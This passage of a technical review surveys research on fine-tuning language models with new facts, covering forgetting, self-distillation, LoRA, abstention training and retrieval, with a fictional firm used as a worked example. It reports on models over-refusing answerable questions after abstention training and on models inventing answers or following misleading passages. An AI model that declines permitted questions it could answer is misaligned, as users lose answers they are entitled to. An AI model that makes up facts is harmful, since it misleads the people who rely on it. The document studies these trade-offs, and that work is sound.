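| Llama 3.1 8B, OpenScholar | 0.650, 0.628 | 0.400, 0.327 |
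| Qwen2.5 7B, SciLitLLM | 0.652, 0.598 | 0.250, 0.212 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, SciLitLLM | 0.667, 0.604 | 0.323, 0.278 |
| Qwen3 8B, S1-Base | 0.671, 0.605 | 0.274, 0.164 |
| Qwen3 32B, S1-Base | 0.660, 0.608 | 0.373, 0.231 |

The reference scores fell in every pair, partly because some tuned models listed fewer references (the larger SciTulu averaged 2.1, compared with 5.1 for Tulu). Support for claims hardly changed in the SciTulu pairs and fell by 5 to 7 points in the SciLitLLM and S1-Base pairs. SciLitLLM and S1-Base had further pre-training on scientific documents, while SciTulu and OpenScholar had only instruction tuning. This fits the poor results from training on documents elsewhere, but the four families differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't establish the cause.

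The abstract's statement that science-tuned models are less reliable on every type of error is true only of the averages. OpenScholar scored higher than Llama (0.629 to 0.604) on a second measure, which checked claims by web search. The table's measure of support also agreed poorly with human judges, scoring 0.05 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The web-based measure scored 0.27, and the human judges' agreement with each other was only 0.30. Abu Ahmad and colleagues therefore give good reason not to assume that scientific text makes a model more factual, but much weaker evidence that it makes a model less factual.

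### A training set for Ostrey Barometers

The Ostrey page contains about 12 facts, counting each name, place, date and amount separately. The quantities below are a reasonable starting point based on these experiments, but none of the experiments tested this recipe.

| Material | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten versions of the page | 40 | A version that starts with the 1952 fire and names the firm in every sentence |
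| Questions about single facts | 120 | "Who ran Ostrey Barometers' works in Hull?" (Tobias Renn) |
| Reversed questions | 36 | "What was Tobias Renn's job at Ostrey Barometers?" (manager of the Hull works) |
| Combined questions | 20 | "How long after its founding did Ostrey Barometers open a second works?" (23 years) |
| Questions the page can't answer | 40 | "How many people did Ostrey Barometers employ in 1920?" (the firm's history doesn't say) |
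| Questions about known facts | 120 | "Who founded the Ford Motor Company?" (Henry Ford) |

For a 400-word page, the rewritten versions and the questions about the firm total about 20,000 words. That's close to the 10,000 characters per fact that Zhao and colleagues used. The questions include reversed ones because models that learn a fact in one direction often can't state it in the other.

The unanswerable questions need to resemble the answerable ones. If every question about staff numbers gets a refusal and every question about managers gets a name, the model can learn to refuse by topic and will still invent a manager for a works in Leeds. So the set should include questions about who managed the Hull works, whose manager is on the page, the Whitby workshop, whose manager isn't, and the Leeds works, which never existed. The known facts should cover founders, opening dates, managers and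 sale prices, and the base model must already answer questions about them reliably.

All 12 facts have to be in the training data, but some wordings can be kept for the test. The training data should exclude two of the ten questions about each fact, some of the combined questions, a separate group of unanswerable questions, and the known facts that the tester will use to check for forgetting.

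## Choosing the model size and training settings

A short training run preserves most of what a model learned earlier but leaves many of the new facts unlearned, so the model still guesses when asked about them. A long run teaches the model the new facts but damages its recall of old ones. Rewording the source text helps the model learn more from the same facts, but the training settings also affect how much it learns and forgets.

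### When to stop

Gekhman and colleagues trained one version of their model only on facts it could not already recall. It answered 37.5% of the test questions correctly when they stopped training early, but only 25.8% after 50 epochs. The early version had learned only a small share of the facts in its training data, while the later one could repeat all of them. A company that wanted answers about its own records would therefore get mostly guesses from the early version, despite its higher test score.

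The researchers chose the early stopping point by accuracy on a separate set of questions, none of them about the training facts, so that accuracy doesn't measure how well the model learned the source. Someone training on the Ostrey page should instead save a copy of the model after every epoch and test each copy on both questions about the page and held-out known facts. Suppose the copy from epoch 4 gets 5 of the 12 Ostrey facts and 95% of the known facts right, and the copy from epoch 15 gets all 12 Ostrey facts and 85% of the known facts right. The later copy is better for an assistant that only answers questions about the firm, but probably worse for a general one.

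Stopping training early may not protect known facts of the same kind as the new ones. When Dang and colleagues used only new facts for one kind of fact, accuracy on known facts of that kind was 52% lower in relative terms after one epoch, 54% after three, 53% after five and 49% after 20. The model had learned about half of the new facts by the third epoch and over 95% by the 20th, so most of the gap appeared before the model had learned most of the new facts. Some of this early gap may be due to a lack of practice at that kind of question.

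Epochs are also a poor measure of how much training a model has had, because the number of weight updates in an epoch depends on other settings. In a separate experiment, Dang and colleagues joined the questions into running text, trained on it for one epoch, and changed one setting at a time. The table shows accuracy on known facts, averaged over the four kinds:

| Setting | All training facts known | That kind of fact all new |
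|---|---|---|
| Original (batches of 16, pieces of up to 512 tokens) | 56% | 51% |
| Batches of 1 | 42% | 5% |
| Pieces of up to 32 tokens | 49% | 10% |
| Ten times as much data | 72% | 9% |

All three changes increase the number of updates, and the researchers conclude that the extra updates cause the damage. The evidence doesn't fully establish this, since smaller batches also make each update noisier. The result still matters to anyone who cuts the batch size to fit a model onto a small graphics card. Adding up the gradients from several small batches before each update keeps the number of updates the same.

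### Training only the attention layers

Each layer of a typical language model has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which then processes each token separately. Earlier research suggests that the feed-forward parts hold many of the stored facts. Kaplan and colleagues therefore tried training some parts of their 1.5-billion-parameter model while freezing the rest (leaving those weights unchanged). Half the training facts were new to the model.

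| Parts trained | New facts correct | Known training facts correct | Held-out known facts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 1.0% | 94.6% | 93.1% |
| Feed-forward, output matrices only | 8.6% | 95.6% | 91.8% |
| Feed-forward, input matrices only | 24.2% | 97.7% | 88.3% |
| All feed-forward matrices | 94.1% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| Everything | 94.6% | 99.0% | 78.0% |
| Everything, with no new facts in the data | – | 99.9% | 95.8% |

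Training only the attention layers preserved old knowledge because the model learned almost nothing new. After such training on the Ostrey page, a model would be able to answer questions, but its answer about who managed the Hull works would still be a guess. The method is more useful for teaching a base model to answer questions or write in a company's style when the training data happen to contain unfamiliar facts.

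The paper is inconsistent about how well this works. According to an appendix, preventing forgetting requires training a single matrix in the attention part rather than the whole part. But in the table cited there, the run that trained the whole attention part has the highest held-out accuracy of any run with new facts in the data. The result is worth checking on your own model.

### Keeping the model close to an earlier copy

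Self-distillation lets the model learn the new facts but penalises it for moving far from its earlier predictions. Kaplan and colleagues first trained the model on known facts for one epoch, so that it learned the question format. They kept a frozen copy of this model, called the teacher, and went on training the original, called the student, on known and new facts together. The student's loss was

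L = L_task + λ × L_distill

L_distill = τ² × average over tokens of KL(teacher ‖ student)

L_task is the ordinary next-token loss, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. KL measures how far the student's probabilities q have moved from the teacher's probabilities p:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) log(p(y)/q(y))

If the teacher gives Italy 90% and Greece 10%, and the student gives them 60% and 40%, the KL is 0.23. A temperature τ below 1 makes both sets of probabilities sharper before the comparison, and a τ above 1 makes them flatter. The researchers used λ = 1 and τ = 0.5.

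With this penalty, accuracy on held-out known facts ended about 2 points below its peak, compared with about 15 points for ordinary training. The student still answered 93.4% of questions about the new facts correctly, against 94.6% without the penalty. In the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, held-out accuracy ended at about 95%, while ordinary training left it between 85% and 86%. The method also protected some facts that the 1.5-billion-parameter model knew less reliably. Accuracy on MaybeKnown facts ended at about 58% instead of 43%, but the method didn't help with WeaklyKnown facts.

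It may seem odd that the student can learn an answer the teacher doesn't know. For a one-token answer with τ = 1, the total loss is lowest when

student's probabilities = (correct answer + λ × teacher's probabilities) / (1 + λ)

where "correct answer" means 100% on the right token. With λ = 1, the right token gets at least half of the probability, so it is always the student's first choice. This is also true at τ = 0.5. But much of the remaining probability can stay on the teacher's guesses. A model that always picks the most probable token would name Tobias Renn, while one that samples its answers might still say James Whitfield fairly often. This follows from the formula and isn't something the study tested, but it is a good reason to test a self-distilled model with the sampling settings its users will have.

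Using the model from before any training as the teacher slowed the learning of new facts and gave the lowest held-out accuracy of the options tried, perhaps because that model hadn't yet learned the question format. Teachers saved after more than one epoch protected old facts less well. A smaller λ allowed more forgetting, and a larger one slowed learning.

The method's main drawback is that it requires running a second copy of the model during training. The penalty may not require the teacher's full output, though. In a test with invented places, applying it only to the teacher's 76 most probable tokens at each position limited forgetting to about 3 points. Applying it to 76 random tokens left forgetting at about 10 points, the same as with ordinary training.

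### A test on ordinary instruction data

Kaplan and colleagues also tried both methods on the 15,000 Alpaca examples described earlier. They measured instruction following with AlpacaEval, in which a judge model compares the tested model's responses to 200 instructions with reference responses. They tested known facts with the same 229 held-out questions as before.

| Training | Responses preferred to the reference | Known facts correct at the end |
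|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8% | 82% |
| Ordinary | 50.5% | 79.5% |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 85.2% |
| Attention layers only | 47.2% | 86.0% |

Self-distillation kept the benefit of instruction tuning without the loss of facts. Its lead over ordinary training in preferred responses is too small to mean much, since the untrained model's score ranged from 37.8% to 39.8% in three runs of the same test. The gap in known facts is about 13 questions.

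Stopping early might have worked just as well here. Ordinary training reached 86.9% on known facts after three epochs, higher than either method reached at any point. The table gives instruction-following scores after the fourth epoch, so it doesn't show how stopping after the third would have affected them. Stopping early is less attractive with a source like the Ostrey page, because the model needs the extra training to learn the facts.

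### Putting known facts last

Dang and colleagues' method, KnownPatch, changes only the order of the training data. The model trains first on new facts and then on a small set of known ones. The known facts made up 5%, 10% or 20% of all the training data. With 300 new examples, that would be about 16, 33 or 75 known examples.

The researchers compared this with training on the same examples in random order. With a 20% share, accuracy on known facts about the invented people came close to that of a model trained only on known facts, and accuracy on real-world questions was slightly higher. Even a 5% share did substantially better than the random order. The method also worked when the final examples left out one kind of fact.

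Dang and colleagues credit the improvement to renewed attention to the names in the questions, although their own penalty experiment suggests that attention is only part of the explanation. A bigger gap for someone training on a source is that these tests cover only known facts. They don't cover the new facts the model had just learned, which training on known facts at the end could weaken. KnownPatch takes little enough compute to try on the Ostrey page, but the source questions need to be rerun after the final stage.

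### LoRA, weight decay and the learning rate

A cheaper approach is to limit how much the weights can change. Kaplan and colleagues compared several ways of doing this on the same mix of known and new facts, and reported each method at its best setting:

| Method | Held-out known facts correct | New facts correct |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary full fine-tuning | 78.0% | 94.6% |
| Weight decay, which shrinks all weights towards zero | 80.4% | 90.9% |
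| A penalty for moving away from earlier weights | 80.9% | 94.9% |
| The same idea, with more protection for weights that matter to known facts | 82.6% | 94.8% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 83.4% | 94.8% |
| Self-distillation | 90.8% | 93.4% |

None of the weight-based methods performed nearly as well as self-distillation, and making them stricter mostly stopped the model from learning. A stronger version of the penalty in the fourth row raised held-out accuracy to 86.9%, but the model learned only 44.4% of the new facts. The strongest weight decay made training fail. Kaplan and colleagues' explanation is that these penalties limit the size of a change regardless of which stored facts it disturbs.

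Gekhman and colleagues left open whether their findings hold for LoRA, and the LoRA result partly answers this. Models trained with LoRA forgot somewhat less than those trained with full fine-tuning and learned more slowly, but the pattern was the same. The rank is the width of the small matrices LoRA adds, so a higher rank allows more complex changes. Rank 16 scored 81.4% on held-out facts, slightly worse than rank 64. Only two ranks were tested, so this is weak evidence for choosing a higher one, but it does suggest that a low rank isn't a reliable way to protect old knowledge.

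Pletenev and colleagues trained an adapter of rank 1, the lowest possible, on the feed-forward matrices of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. It had only about 1.8 million parameters, or 0.02% of the model, but after ten epochs it had learned 98% of 3,000 new facts. A small source is therefore unlikely to need a high rank just to fit its facts.

The small adapter still did a lot of damage. Before training, the model had answered 2,732 questions correctly with every prompt. The table shows how many of these it could no longer answer with any prompt:

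| New facts | No known facts added | One known fact per new fact | Ten known facts per new fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 153 |
| 10 | 409 | 709 | 512 |
| 50 | 392 | 275 | 501 |
| 100 | 314 | 425 | 618 |
| 500 | – | 802 | 1,134 |

Training on ten facts took only ten weight updates, one per epoch, but the model lost 15% of these well-known facts. Adding ten known facts for each new one increased the losses every time. The larger training sets also required many more updates, which would fit Dang and colleagues' explanation. Pletenev and colleagues still call adding known facts "a winning strategy". They base this on a broader measure that counts any rise or fall in how reliably the model answers. On that measure, adding ten known facts per new one reduced the losses most clearly with 3,000 new facts, but in that case the model learned only 48% of the new facts.

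The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, may have contributed to this damage. Pletenev and colleagues used 0.001, which is 20 times the rate in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments, although LoRA usually needs a higher rate than full fine-tuning. In the interference account, a higher rate causes more forgetting. But a lower rate needs more updates to learn the same facts, so it might not help overall. Kaplan and colleagues chose their rate by weighing learning speed against damage but don't show results for the others they tried. Pletenev and colleagues mention trying several rates and ranks, but their main results use only one of each. The best advice these studies support is to try two or three rates and compare them once the model has learned the same number of source facts at each rate.

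LoRA's results also depend on which matrices it changes. Many LoRA setups add matrices only to the attention layers, and Kaplan and colleagues' freezing experiment suggests that such setups would learn few new facts at an ordinary learning rate. If a LoRA model still invents answers about its source after many epochs, adding the feed-forward matrices is worth trying before raising the rank.

### Whether smaller models do worse

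Kaplan and colleagues provide the clearest comparison of model sizes. Including new facts in training lowered scores on held-out known facts by 17.8 points in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and by 11 to 12 points in the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models. The difference between sizes was smaller on MaybeKnown facts, where scores fell by about 21 points in the small model and 18 to 19 in the larger ones. This suggests that smaller models lose somewhat more, but the study has only one small model.

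The results from Dang and colleagues point the other way. The table shows the relative fall in accuracy when one kind of fact was all new, compared with a model of the same size trained only on known facts:

| Model | Training | Known facts of that kind | Real-world questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3 epochs | 50% | 11% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 1 epoch | 52% | 7% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 3 epochs | 54% | 18% |
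| Qwen 3 8B | 1 epoch, half the learning rate | 81% | 13% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 1 epoch, half the learning rate | 74% | 10% |

The larger models lost more of the affected kind of fact despite gentler training. They may have learned more from each example and so changed more in one epoch. Because the training settings differ, the table can't show that size makes the damage worse, but it doesn't suggest that larger models are safe either. Results on real-world questions show no clear trend and varied widely depending on which kind of fact was new.

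Fine-tuning can also affect models of similar size very differently. When Pletenev and colleagues trained models on one new fact and one known fact, Llama 3.1 8B became less reliable on 5.4% of all the facts tested, and Mistral 7B on 11.4%.

A study of much easier training data shows the same thing among the smallest models. Khadangi, Sartipi and colleagues (2025), in *Noise Augmented Fine Tuning for Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, used LoRA to train five models on 832 simple general-knowledge questions. They also tried adding random noise to the activations of some layers during training, with a penalty if the noise changed the model's predictions. Another model, Grok 3, graded the answers to 208 test questions:

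| Model | Before training | After ordinary fine-tuning | Best result with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 26.4% | 28.8% | 36.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 48.6% | 54.0% | 55.8% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 50.6% | 47.6% | 54.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.0% | 66.4% | 70.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 70.6% | 77.2% | 78.4% |

Only Gemma got worse with ordinary fine-tuning. Llama 3.2 1B and the even smaller Qwen model both improved, so Gemma's size can't be the reason. It may matter more that Gemma was the instruction-tuned version, or the 3-point fall on 208 questions could be chance. The noise results look better than they should because the last column shows the best of several settings, chosen using the test questions. Gemma's scores ranged from 43.8% to 54.6% across those settings. The training questions were meant to be easy for a language model, so the experiment doesn't show whether noise helps a model learn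 new facts without inventing others.

Small models' most consistent disadvantage is that they know less before fine-tuning starts, as the first column shows. A 0.5-billion-parameter model answered about a quarter of these simple questions correctly, while the 7-billion-parameter one answered about 70%. A small model therefore has more gaps to fill with guesses when a question goes beyond its source. The evidence is mixed on whether small models also forget more of what they knew, and none of these studies counted how many details models of different sizes invented about the same new source.

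## Training the model to decline, or giving it the source at answer time

More training on the Ostrey page won't stop a model from inventing a manager for a Leeds works that never existed. Developers can instead train the model to decline such questions, or put the page in the prompt so that the model reads the facts rather than recalling them.

### Building examples of "I don't know"

The questions in abstention examples need care, because a model that trains on refusals to questions it could have answered may become needlessly cautious.

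Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) developed an early method, *R-Tuning*. They asked a model every question in a training set and compared its answers with the reference answers. They then trained it on the correct answers, followed by "I am sure" where the model had been right and "I am unsure" where it had been wrong. In one variant, the expression of uncertainty replaced the answer. Another version, which needed no reference answers, asked the model each question ten times and marked the half of the questions with the least consistent answers as unsure.

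The researchers scored how well a model's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones. On factual questions from unfamiliar subject areas, R-Tuning produced a higher score than ordinary fine-tuning for a 13-billion-parameter model (77.3% versus 64.1%) but a lower one for a 7-billion-parameter model (74.6% versus 78.1%).

R-Tuning also doesn't suit the Ostrey page itself. Before training, the model fails nearly every question about the firm, so the method would label "Tobias Renn" as unsure even if the model later learned it well. Questions about things that don't exist avoid this problem because training on the source can't teach the model an answer to them.

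### 800 training runs with invented terms

In *Inducing Epistemological Humility in Large Language Models*, Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel (2026) tested such questions in a controlled experiment. They used 676 invented terms, after checking three search engines and a large training corpus to make sure nobody used them. Each question about an invented term also included a real one. For example, one asked how bad publicity affects a company's reputation "in the midst of an information cascade flux". Larger models wrote the training answers, which explain the real term and state that the model has no information about the invented one. Other training questions used only real terms.

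The resulting dataset, HypoTermInstruct, supplied 8,961 training examples. The researchers put them into a mix of 68,856 general instruction examples, removing the same number of ordinary ones. They drew 100 random combinations of LoRA settings and trained each model twice with each combination, once with the new examples and once without. Four starting models made 800 runs. The table shows the median change within pairs, in percentage points:

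| Starting model | Handling of invented terms | Supported claims in biographies | General knowledge | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | +0.19 | +0.39 | −0.26 | −1.87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | +1.15 | +0.86 | −0.26 | −0.58 |
| Gemma 3 4B, base | +24.95 | +0.69 | −0.35 | −2.29 |
| Gemma 3 4B, instruction-tuned | +25.91 | +0.61 | −0.31 | −0.46 |

Gemma improved greatly on invented terms, but Llama hardly improved. The researchers suggest that learning the behaviour required changes to almost all of Llama's adapter, but mainly to one part of Gemma's. The training settings may also have limited Llama's improvement. Half of the learning rates the researchers could draw were below about 0.000016, which is low for LoRA, so the median may understate what well-chosen settings would achieve.

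The side effects were small. The losses in safety were statistically significant only for the base models, which had no earlier safety training. Instruction following fell slightly in Llama, though the drop was statistically significant only in the base model, and it didn't change significantly in Gemma. Explicit refusals of questions about real terms rose by at most 1.8 points. Answers that ignored the real term became less common, so the share of useful answers rose in all four models.

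It's less clear that the models learned a general habit of admitting ignorance. The test terms differed from the training terms, but both came from the same process, and terms like "Nano-Sync Fusion Technology" have a recognisable style that a model could learn to spot. On a test without invented terms, which measured support for claims in biographies, the score rose by less than one point. Questions about a Leeds works or the firm's headcount in 1920 contain no strange words either, so training on invented terms may not help with them.

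The researchers also argue that the training left stored knowledge intact, because the direction inside the model that separates real terms from invented ones was almost at right angles to the direction for knowledge, with an average cosine similarity of at most 0.02. But two random directions in Llama's 4,096-dimensional vector space typically have a cosine of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, so chance would produce the same result. The small drop in general knowledge is better evidence that little was lost.

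### What declining costs

Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DECLINECRAFT*, measured refusals of answerable and unanswerable questions. They wrote 1,000 questions about the video game Minecraft. For each one, a search program found five passages from the game's wiki as it stood in March 2025 and added them to the prompt, a method called retrieval. The wiki contained the answers to 700 questions. The other 300 concerned later additions to the game, such as copper horse armour. To abstain correctly, a model had to admit that it lacked the information rather than claim, for example, that copper horse armour doesn't exist.

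Three of the models had special training in abstention. Each started from an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model:

| Model | Unanswerable questions correctly declined | Answerable questions attempted | Accuracy on all answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 35.7% | – | 49.1% |
| Trust-Align 3B | 89.3% | 43.6% | 22.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 57.0% | – | 57.9% |
| Trust-Align 7B | 89.7% | 42.7% | 24.5% |
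| Qwen2.5 3B with Abstain-R1's prompt | 75.7% | 75.9% | – |
| Abstain-R1 3B | 87.7% | 73.1% | 44.9% |

Trust-Align 3B declined 395 of the 700 answerable questions. The original model had scored 43.2% on those questions, so Trust-Align 3B declined many that the original had answered correctly. On the questions it attempted, Trust-Align 3B was about as accurate as the original (52.2% against 50.3%). The comparison is somewhat unfair to Trust-Align 3B, because its developers trained it to answer only from the supplied passages, while the benchmark also accepts answers from memory.

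Giving Abstain-R1's prompt to the untrained Qwen model raised correct abstention by 40 points, and the training added only 12 more. A better prompt is therefore worth trying before training a model to decline.

*slm125m-live-sft · cautious* describes the same trade-off in two 125-million-parameter models that answer from a supplied passage. Adding 40,000 human-written examples, a third of them unanswerable, cut invented answers to unanswerable questions from 85% to 19% but raised refusals of answerable questions from 17% to 55%. On legal and financial passages, about 62% of both models' answers were still unsupported.

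### One score for answers, inventions and refusals

Suppose a tester has three versions of the Ostrey model, trained with no abstention examples, some, or many. The tester asks each version 60 questions with an answer on the page and 40 without one. The results are made up for illustration:

| Abstention examples | Right | Wrong, answer on the page | Refused, answer on the page | Invented, no answer on the page | Refused, no answer on the page |
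|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 15 | 0 | 34 | 6 |
| Some | 40 | 8 | 12 | 12 | 28 |
| Many | 30 | 4 | 26 | 4 | 36 |

A simple score gives one point for a right answer, nothing for a refusal, and a penalty of k for any false answer:

score = right − k × (wrong + invented)

If a false answer carries no penalty, the version without abstention examples scores highest, with 45 points. At k = 0.5, that version scores 20.5, the middle version 30 and the most cautious version 26, so the middle version is best. At k = 1, the scores are −4, 20 and 22, and the most cautious version is best. If one false answer does more harm than 3.75 right answers do good, even the most cautious version scores below zero, and a model that refused every question would be better.

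The ranking also depends on the mix of questions. If only 10 of every 100 questions from users have no answer on the page, and each version behaves as before, the scores at k = 1 become 36.5, 45 and 38, so the middle version is now ahead. The tester should estimate both k and the share of unanswerable questions before deciding how many abstention examples to add.

### Fine-tuning compared with retrieval

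Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*, ran an influential early comparison, using 910 multiple-choice questions about recent events in the United States. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, ran a similar test on events from 2024, with questions meant to require several facts. Both tested Mistral 7B:

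| Method | Correct, 2023 events | Correct, 2024 events |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.1% | 27.6% |
| Retrieval | 87.5% | 65.4% |
| Training on the plain text | 50.4% | 32.0% |
| Training on the text and paraphrases | 58.8% | – |
| Training on questions | – | 81.3% |
| Training on the text and paraphrases, plus retrieval | 83.0% | – |

Retrieval easily beat training on text in both studies. Training also made the models worse at using retrieved passages. In the 2023 study, all three scored lower with retrieval after fine-tuning than before. Llama 2 7B fell from 58.5% to 32.6% after training on the plain text.

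The 81.3% for training on questions may be weak evidence that the model learned facts, although it appears to favour fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues trained the model to pick one of four options, while the model that answered from retrieved passages had no such training. They also applied LoRA only to attention matrices, an approach that taught almost no new facts in Kaplan and colleagues' experiment. The model may have learned to recognise what a correct option usually looks like. A multiple-choice test also can't measure how often a model would invent an answer of its own.

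Abonizio and colleagues asked for written answers instead, and their set of 117 news articles is closer in size to a company's document collection. Retrieving the single best-matching article worked nearly as well as supplying the right one, but retrieving five shorter passages worked much less well. Training on varied rewrites, up to 40 per article, worked almost as well as retrieving whole articles, though some rewrites were question-answer pairs that may have resembled the test. When the researchers added retrieved news to the prompts of unrelated tests, accuracy fell further than with any training method except one, so a system that also handles general questions needs a way to leave out irrelevant passages.

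### Inventions with the source in the prompt

*DECLINECRAFT* shows how much retrieval reduces invention, because Thakur and colleagues also ran every model without it. On average, retrieval raised correct abstention from 17.1% to 56.4% of unanswerable questions. Attempts to answer them fell from about half to about 30%, with false claims that the item doesn't exist making up the rest. Small models improved too:

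| Model | Correctly declined, without and with retrieval | Accuracy on answerable questions, without and with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 25.7%, 56.7% | 14.7%, 53.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 27.3%, 50.7% | 12.3%, 60.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 23.0%, 35.0% | 17.1%, 64.4% |

Letting models request up to two extra rounds of passages lowered correct abstention to 46.4% and raised accuracy by less than a point. Passages that are related to a question but insufficient to answer it seem to make a model more likely to answer.

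Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, measured how often models still make up answers when all the documents are in the prompt. With about 32,000 tokens of documents, and at the temperature that suited each model best, Llama 3.2 1B made up answers to 47% of the unanswerable questions, Llama 3.1 8B to 40% and Qwen3 8B to 27%. GLM 4.5, a far larger model, did so for 1.2%. The original Qwen3 4B had a rate of 57% and a later release of the same size had 25%, so size doesn't explain all of the differences between models. These prompts were about 60 times as long as the Ostrey page, so the rates may be lower for a short source.

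Results on legal questions are similar. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) reports hallucinations in 48.3% of answers about European data protection law from the worst system, which used Llama 3 8B, and in 20.1% from the best, which used GPT-5.

Errors in the source are harder for a model to handle than gaps. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) edited passages to support a wrong answer. Models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters declined reliably when the evidence was missing, but they answered 41.6% of the questions that came with a misleading passage, even when told to abstain if necessary. Most of those answers repeated the planted error. An outdated price list could mislead a model in the same way.

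### When each choice is better

A source as short as the Ostrey page should go in the prompt. The whole page is only about 530 tokens, so the model doesn't need a search that might miss the right passage, and the prompt can include an instruction to answer only from the page. In *DECLINECRAFT*, models given that instruction with retrieval declined 33% to 78% of answerable questions, but the single passage they received was often the wrong one.

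Putting the page in the prompt also takes less computation at first. The 20,000-word training set from the earlier section has about 27,000 tokens. Training takes about three times as much computation per token as reading, so 15 epochs on this set take roughly as much as reading the page 2,300 times. Fine-tuning could save computation after about that many questions, but the number would be much higher if the server stored its processed copy of the page.

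Retrieval is better when the source is too long for the prompt, changes often or contains figures that must be exact. Someone can correct a document without retraining the model, and a user can check an answer against the passage. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, the best-trained model did as well on trivia as a model with the documents in its prompt, but scored 18 points lower on company filings.

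Fine-tuning on the source makes more sense when the facts are stable and don't fit in the prompt, or when search keeps missing the right passages. It may also help with questions that draw on the source as a whole. *CRMA* (2026) reports a small pilot on personal notes in which a fine-tuned 1.1-billion-parameter model did better than retrieval on questions that required inference, even though the retrieval system used a stronger model. The fine-tuning data should include many rewrites of the source and examples of abstention, and a score like the one above can then check whether the refusals do more good than harm.

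A company that wants answers in its own style can fine-tune the model on examples written in that style about facts the model already knows, and supply the source in the prompt. It should test how well the model reads a source before and after fine-tuning, given how much of that ability Llama 2 lost in the 2023 study.
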